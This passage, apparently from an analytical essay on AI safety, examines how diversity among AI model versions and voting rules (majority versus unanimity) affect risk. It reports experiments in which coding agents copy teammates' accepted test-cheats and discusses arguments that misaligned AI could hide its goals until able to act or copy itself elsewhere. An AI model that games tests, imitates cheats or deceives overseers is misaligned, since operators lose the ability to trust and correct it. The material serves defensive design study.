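Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and usually weakened when the student's instructions changed after training. Feng and colleagues also found little transfer when they retrained all the weights on about 26,000 examples. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when they trained the smallest added set. But transfer grew with more data, and Tang and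 colleagues produced it by retraining all the weights. An operator therefore cannot rely on the training method to prevent transfer, and training a small added set to leave a model mostly unchanged may cause more transfer than retraining all the weights.

Using two base models offers some protection against copying hidden traits. If the operator trains version B only on data from people or from version A, hidden traits in B's instances are much less likely to pass to B's successor. But regularly exchanging training data would also make the two versions' mistakes more alike.

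### Cheating that agents can read

Agents can also learn from work they read, without retraining. In Vaid's teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record also cheated.

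Each team and network in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments cannot show whether mixing models slows the spread. Vaid separately showed other models a cheat that had been accepted. Seeing one such cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and that of gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

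A mixed team might therefore include a member that resists and warns the others. The timing of the warning would matter. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Hu and colleagues came closer to testing a mixed group by showing a cheating model's programs to coders built on 14 different models. The cheating model was built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Honest coders with the same base copied its trick in at most 0.6% of their programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in up to 85%. For a trick that agents can read, copying depended on whether a coder was able and willing to use it, and a shared base made no visible difference. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick at first, but when it retried failed attempts after seeing the test results, it cheated in 15% to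 25% of them.

Adding a different model can therefore make a population more vulnerable if that model is more easily influenced. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports that preferences faded in a group of DeepSeek agents but grew in a group that mixed DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude. That result rests on four runs of the mixed group, and DeepSeek was the only model tested in a uniform group. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an ideology to survive less well in a mixed pool, but did not test this. They did find large differences between models. For example, a message calling for AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

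Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when a rare cheat will spread. Each new coder sees k earlier programs that passed the test. Let θ₁ be the probability that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ the probability that it passes when none are. The cheat spreads if

R = kθ₁/u₀

is greater than 1, and dies out if R is less than 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.63 on tasks that coders pass 80% of the time, but 1.67 on tasks that they pass 30% of the time. On hard tasks there are fewer honest programs to dilute the cheats. The test acts as a selector here, since only programs that pass reach the next coder, so ideas can undergo selection even when the number of instances never changes.

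Agents that build on one another's work need a shared record, and Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Instances that only vote do not need to see one another's answers. If the operator keeps the seven instances apart until their votes are counted, none can learn from another how to cheat.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to have much worse results than a few cheating programs. He argues that AI systems vary and compete, and that competition will favour those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as among relatives or where others return favours, and those conditions are unlikely to protect people from far more capable AI systems.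 AI systems can also multiply much faster than animals, so harmful traits could develop quickly.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. A process can meet these minimal conditions and still be very unlike evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas across lineages, whereas wild species mostly change by small, unplanned steps. They compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders choose which individuals reproduce and can favour docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced on their own could be very dangerous.

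In terms of the Price equation, the dispute is about the sign of Cov(w, z) when z is selfishness. Selection favours selfish instances only if selfishness leads to more copies, which depends on who controls the copying. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason the covariance might be small. If AI systems are equally good at gaining resources and influence whatever their final goals, no set of values has much advantage over another.

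The same distinction appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that he agrees uncontrolled evolution is dangerous, and argue that uncertainty about its timing is no reason to delay precautions.

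A redundant population with protected master versions is a breeder scenario, so the critics' argument applies well to it. But domestication is less reassuring when breeders cannot see the trait they are selecting for. A dog breeder can usually tell whether a dog bites, whereas the orchestrators that Hu and colleagues tested were selecting for correct programs and still favoured a cheat. An operator who selects for good behaviour in tests may get instances that are merely good at passing tests. The result could be selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, but undetected cheating is more likely.

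Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce without something to measure. Measurement is fairly easy in a redundant population, because the operator starts every instance and can record its master version, its test results and how many copies are made from it. With fixed quotas, each version's share should stay constant until someone decides to change it. If a share changes without such a decision, selection or chance is already altering the population, and the operator can restore the quotas while the original versions are still a majority.

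## Deciding how much diversity to use and where

Quotas and resets keep a mix of master versions steady, but the designer has to choose the mix. A population can have one version, a few, or a different one for every instance. Different versions can do the same job or check one another's work.

### If the first design decides everything

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that most advanced AI systems will be very similar, whether or not anyone plans it. Training a system will cost far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing system. Rivals who train their own will imitate a method that has worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which tends to carry its goals forward.

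A system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended, and misaligned otherwise. If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems will seldom exist at the same time, so the goals of the first advanced system largely determine the outcome. He did not expect a small early failure to warn people, because misaligned systems with the same goal could all behave well until they were likely to succeed together.

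Researchers who replied to Hubinger disputed several steps of his argument. One expected systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data, and thought alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its goal. The reward models that kept their base models' biases after identical training give his answer some support. The same critic expected people to catch early, clumsy deceptions, but another participant compared misaligned systems to a ship's crew who plan a mutiny and keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

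They also disagreed about whether separate training runs would go wrong in the same way. Hubinger thought they would, because similar training favours similar goals that are simpler than the intended one and take its place. If so, training one design several times gives little protection, and the designer has to change the training method. If chance has more influence on a system's goal, repeated runs of one method might produce some aligned instances.

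Hubinger was predicting what organisations will do, but a designer can choose differently. The Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because its leaders were not sure which would work better.

### How far instances should depart from one design

A simple model from research on AI safety shows what a designer might gain. A base design is misaligned with probability p. Each instance independently departs from the base with probability ε, which makes it aligned if the base is misaligned and misaligned if the base is aligned. When a share x of the instances is misaligned, the probability of catastrophe is c·x^η. Here c is the probability when every instance is misaligned, and η determines how quickly the danger grows with the share. In a large population, x is close to 1 − ε if the base is misaligned and close to ε if it is aligned, so the risk is

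c[p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η].

The table gives the risk when p is 0.1.

| Probability of departure (ε) | Risk, η = 3 | Risk, η = 2 | Risk, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.100c | 0.100c | 0.100c |
| 0.1 | 0.074c | 0.090c | 0.180c |
| 0.25 | 0.056c | 0.113c | 0.300c |
| 0.5 | 0.125c | 0.250c | 0.500c |

All the risk in a uniform population comes from the one case in ten in which the base is misaligned. With η = 3, setting ε to 0.25 makes a quarter of the instances aligned in that case, which reduces the danger from c to (3/4)³c, or 0.42c. In the other nine cases, a quarter of the instances are now misaligned, but this adds a danger of only (1/4)³c, or 0.016c. The total risk falls from 0.1c to 0.056c. At ε = 0.5, half the instances are misaligned whether or not the base is, so the designer loses the advantage of a base that is probably aligned.

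For η above 1, the risk is lowest when

ε/(1 − ε) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(η − 1)).

With p = 0.1 and η = 3, the best ε is exactly 0.25. The best amount of diversity is lower when the base is more trustworthy. If p is 0.01, the best ε is about 0.09, and an ε of 0.25 would carry roughly twice the risk of a uniform population.

When η is 1, danger is proportional to the misaligned share, so the risk depends only on the average share. That average is p + (1 − 2p)ε. It rises with ε whenever p is below a half, because the base is then probably aligned and an instance that departs from it probably becomes misaligned. If p is 10%, raising ε from 0 to 0.25 raises the average share from 10% to 30% and triples the risk.

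Nobody has measured η. It is high if a few aligned instances can stop the rest, for example by exposing a hidden flaw in their code or preserving evidence. It falls if one misaligned instance can do great harm alone, for example by copying itself to an outside computer or sabotaging research, so the operator can raise η by limiting what any one instance can do.

The result also depends heavily on the instances departing independently. If they all depart together, the population is still uniform and the risk at ε = 0.25 is 0.3c, whatever η is. Small populations also gain less. With seven instances, the misaligned share varies by chance, and the risk at η = 3 is 0.082c instead of 0.056c.

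In the model, a change of design is as likely to correct a bad goal as to spoil a good one, but there is little reason to believe this. If an instance departs from an aligned base with probability 0.25 but from a misaligned one with probability only 0.05, the risk is 0.0998c, almost the same as for a uniform population. If the probabilities are swapped, the risk is 0.042c. A designer who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth has no reason to expect diversity to make the population's goals safer.

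### One better design or several

Money spent on extra designs could instead improve the first. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, set out the case for a single design. They assume that a program of complexity C, built with effort E, runs for time t without failing with probability

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where k is a constant. Under this formula, a program that would run for ten years on average has a 90.5% chance of surviving one year. If three teams share the same budget, each program has only a 74.1% chance, and at least two of the three survive with probability 83.3%. The single program wins even though the calculation assumes independent failures. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha almost always favoured one reliable implementation over three that vote.

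Sha's alternative is a simple backup that meets only the safety requirements, much like the secondary computers on an Airbus. If the backup is a tenth as complex and gets half the budget, there is a 99.6% probability that at least one of the two programs runs for the year without failing, assuming a faultless switch between them. The formula illustrates the ideas that more complex programs have more faults and that the last faults are the hardest to find, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

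Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued instead that several diverse versions are more reliable than one good version and worth their cost in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. His argument required voting to reduce failures by a larger factor than the same money could achieve in a single program, but it did not require the versions to fail independently.

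*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used data from two experiments to show that this factor is hard to predict. Among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, a vote of three failed 19 times less often than a single program on average. The researchers imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs. The factor fell to 7 after they removed four and rose to 92 after they removed 15. In the other experiment, with 20 programs under six sets of conditions, the factor was only 2 where single programs were most reliable and 64 where they failed far more often. Neither experiment was designed to test this question, but Littlewood and colleagues considered the results sufficient to reject Hatton's claim as a general rule.

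Extra versions can cost little when AI writes them, which affects how much diversity is worth using. In the 2026 experiment with coding agents, 68% of three-program groups had no failures after voting, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues took this as support for Hatton's position. But voting would not help anyone who could already identify a flawless program.

A few different models can also be more accurate than many copies of one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared voting among 32 answers from one model with voting among one answer from each of four models on 30 competition mathematics problems. The single model's vote was right on 43.3% of the problems, and the four models' vote on 70.0%. Liu also found that voting does not beat the best member when the models differ greatly in strength. A designer who has test questions can therefore decide whether to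 use several models by comparing their vote with the best single model's, spending the same amount on each.

### Where to put the differences

A designer can give every version the same written goal, have a central interpreter explain it, and vary only how the versions reason about the facts. The interpreter is then a single point of failure, and the versions may still have acquired different goals in training.

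Another arrangement uses uniform actors and varied reviewers. Liu tested something close to it by taking 12 answers to each problem from one model, asking three other models to solve the problem without seeing those answers, and choosing the answer on which the other models agreed. On 674 olympiad problems, this method was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a vote among the first model's answers and 62.2% when that model scored its own answers. Choosing perfectly from the 12 would have given 79.1%. On 198 graduate science questions, the gain over the vote was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

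The varied members can instead write the proposals. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared ways of combining such proposals on 42 tasks. It measured how often the result beat a single model's answer, so a rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

| Team and method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Different models, judges choose one answer | 0.810 |
| Copies of one model, judges choose one answer | 0.512 |
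| Different models, majority vote | 0.496 |
| Different models, one model blends the answers | 0.179 |

The win rates shrank by 53% to 67% when judges not involved in the selection did the scoring, so the first figure overstates how well the method works. The order of the results is more reliable than their sizes. That order could explain the conflict between the studies of mixed teams by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which both blended answers instead of choosing one.

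Maryanskyy and colleagues also derive how good the chooser must be. Suppose the best model's answers average 80 points. Choosing at random from the mixed team's answers averages 70, and always choosing the team's best answer averages 90. The chooser must close more than half of that gap for the team to beat the best model alone.

When a population has power to act, it is usually safer to make the actors uniform and the reviewers varied. A reviewer with a different goal can approve a bad plan or block a good one, but it cannot write its own plan. The arrangement is weaker if the actors never propose a sound plan, because then the reviewers can only refuse.

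The designer must also decide whether to run a few master versions or make every instance different. At the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, three designs provide 1.69 effective votes and seven provide 2.10. With seven designs, a tester must compare the goals of 21 pairs, but with three designs there are only three pairs. More variety can help on hard problems. Liu found that increasing a panel from two models to six raised its accuracy on the 30 competition problems from 41% to 73%. But a voting population must also be protected against rare faults in its members' goals, and two or three well-tested versions are easier to understand than seven.

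### Majority or unanimity for irreversible acts

A simple majority vote treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally serious. If an action is irreversible, the designer can require every member to approve it. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear protection systems already follow such a rule, so the plant keeps running only while none of its diverse channels signals a shutdown.

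Liu's results for a panel of four models show what is lost by requiring the panel to be unanimous. The table gives percentages of all the questions in each set, calculated from the published accuracies. An unrestricted panel always gives its most common answer.

| Question set | Wrong answers accepted, no restriction | Three of four must agree: wrong accepted / right blocked | All four must agree: wrong accepted / right blocked |
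|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4.4% | 1.4% / 2.8% | 0.4% / 11.0% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 26.6% | 8.0% / 9.6% | 4.0% / 24.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 9.6% / 15.2% | 3.0% / 26.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.2% | 34.3% / 2.4% | 14.3% / 12.1% |

On MATH-500, raising the requirement from three to four prevents about one wrong answer for every eight right ones it blocks. The change is worthwhile if a wrong act does more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a good one, which is often true when the act is irreversible. On GPQA, the stricter rule blocks fewer than two right answers for each wrong one it prevents, but the panel then answers only 13% of the questions. These accuracies are low for current systems, so the ratio of right answers blocked to wrong answers prevented is more informative than the accuracies themselves.

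Reviewing proofs involves a similar tradeoff. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges marked 1,000 proofs. When a proof needed only a majority vote to pass, 74% of the proofs that passed were sound, and 91% of the sound proofs passed. Requiring a unanimous vote raised the first figure to 86% but lowered the second to 78%.

Even when all the systems are copies of one model, an operator can identify doubtful cases by checking whether the copies agree. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote among three runs of the same model improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. For three of the four models, acting only when all three runs agreed improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but left 38% to 46% of the tasks undone. An operator would need people or other systems to handle those tasks.

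Requiring unanimity does not catch a mistake that every member makes. Liu examined the science questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer and found that the errors reflected shared conventions, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so a panel that must be unanimous approves invalid requests at its members' co-failure rate on those requests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which concerns medical questions, notes that votes look the same whether members agree from knowledge or from a shared misconception. Its method therefore examines how the members came to agree and, if they agreed from the start, the reasons they gave.

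The voting rule also determines whether diversity protects against misaligned goals. We can illustrate this with the earlier model of seven instances, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, now assuming that catastrophe is possible only if misaligned instances can approve an action by themselves.

| Approvals required out of seven | Risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.156c |
| 5 | 0.087c |
| 6 | 0.046c |
| 7 | 0.013c |

A uniform population has a risk of 0.100c under all four rules. Under simple majority rule, this amount of diversity raises the risk, because an aligned base leads to a misaligned majority in 7% of cases. Under unanimity, it cuts the risk to about an eighth of the uniform level. But 88% of these diverse populations contain at least one misaligned instance, which could block every good decision.

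Unanimity is therefore suitable only where refusing is safe. If a dam is about to overflow, requiring unanimity would let one faulty instance keep the gates shut. For less serious decisions, the operator can save effort by consulting a small panel first. Liu accepted an answer when the first two models agreed and otherwise consulted all four. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem. An irreversible act should still go to the full panel, since the first two models may agree on a mistake.

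### From the dominant fault to a choice

The best choice depends mainly on which fault is likely to cause the most harm.

| Dominant fault | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hardware errors, unlucky samples or separate drift | One master version, majority vote and frequent resets |
| Judgments that depend on wording | One master version with differently worded inputs |
| An ambiguous policy | Clarify the policy before adding designs |
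| A false belief or training flaw in the master version | Improve and test that version, then add one or two strong designs whose failures overlap little with its own |
| Hostile text that deceives one design | Reviewers from other developers, each able to refer a request to a person |
| Doubt about the master version's goal | Separately developed designs with a veto over irreversible acts |
| Known differences in goals between designs | One design decides, and the others report facts or raise alarms |
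| Traits that spread through copying | A few master versions with fixed quotas |

The first case is the request to let maintenance software change a live network. The policy is in writing, so testers can prepare invalid requests with known answers. A wrong approval could do lasting damage, while a refusal usually only delays the work. The most likely causes of a wrong approval are a shared misreading of the policy and hostile text in the request. The operator should clarify the policy and then use three strong master versions from different developers, provided they pass the tests for a common goal.

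Requiring every instance to approve would block too many valid requests. If the operator runs three instances of each of three versions, and each instance wrongly refuses a valid request 10% of the time, independently of the others, requiring all nine to approve blocks 61% of valid requests. A better rule is to take a majority vote within each version and require all three versions to approve, which blocks only 8%. Voting within a version masks occasional random errors, and a version that misreads the policy still cannot approve a request by itself. Correlated errors would change both figures, so the operator should measure the correlation.

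The second case is an institution meant to pursue one goal for centuries with nobody outside able to correct it. Many of its decisions concern values and have no known correct answers, so testers cannot tell whether a new design brings useful disagreement or a different goal. One master version is the better choice here, with frequent resets and varied summaries of each case. But Hubinger's warning applies in full, because a misaligned master version would make every instance misaligned. So the founders should develop several candidates by different methods and compare them before choosing one, while people can still reject them all.

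After that choice, the institution could keep two of the other candidates as non-voting reviewers. If either objected to an irreversible act, the institution would pause and investigate before deciding whether to proceed. The reviewers should not receive the master version's updates or train on its output, since either could give them the same mistakes they are meant to catch.
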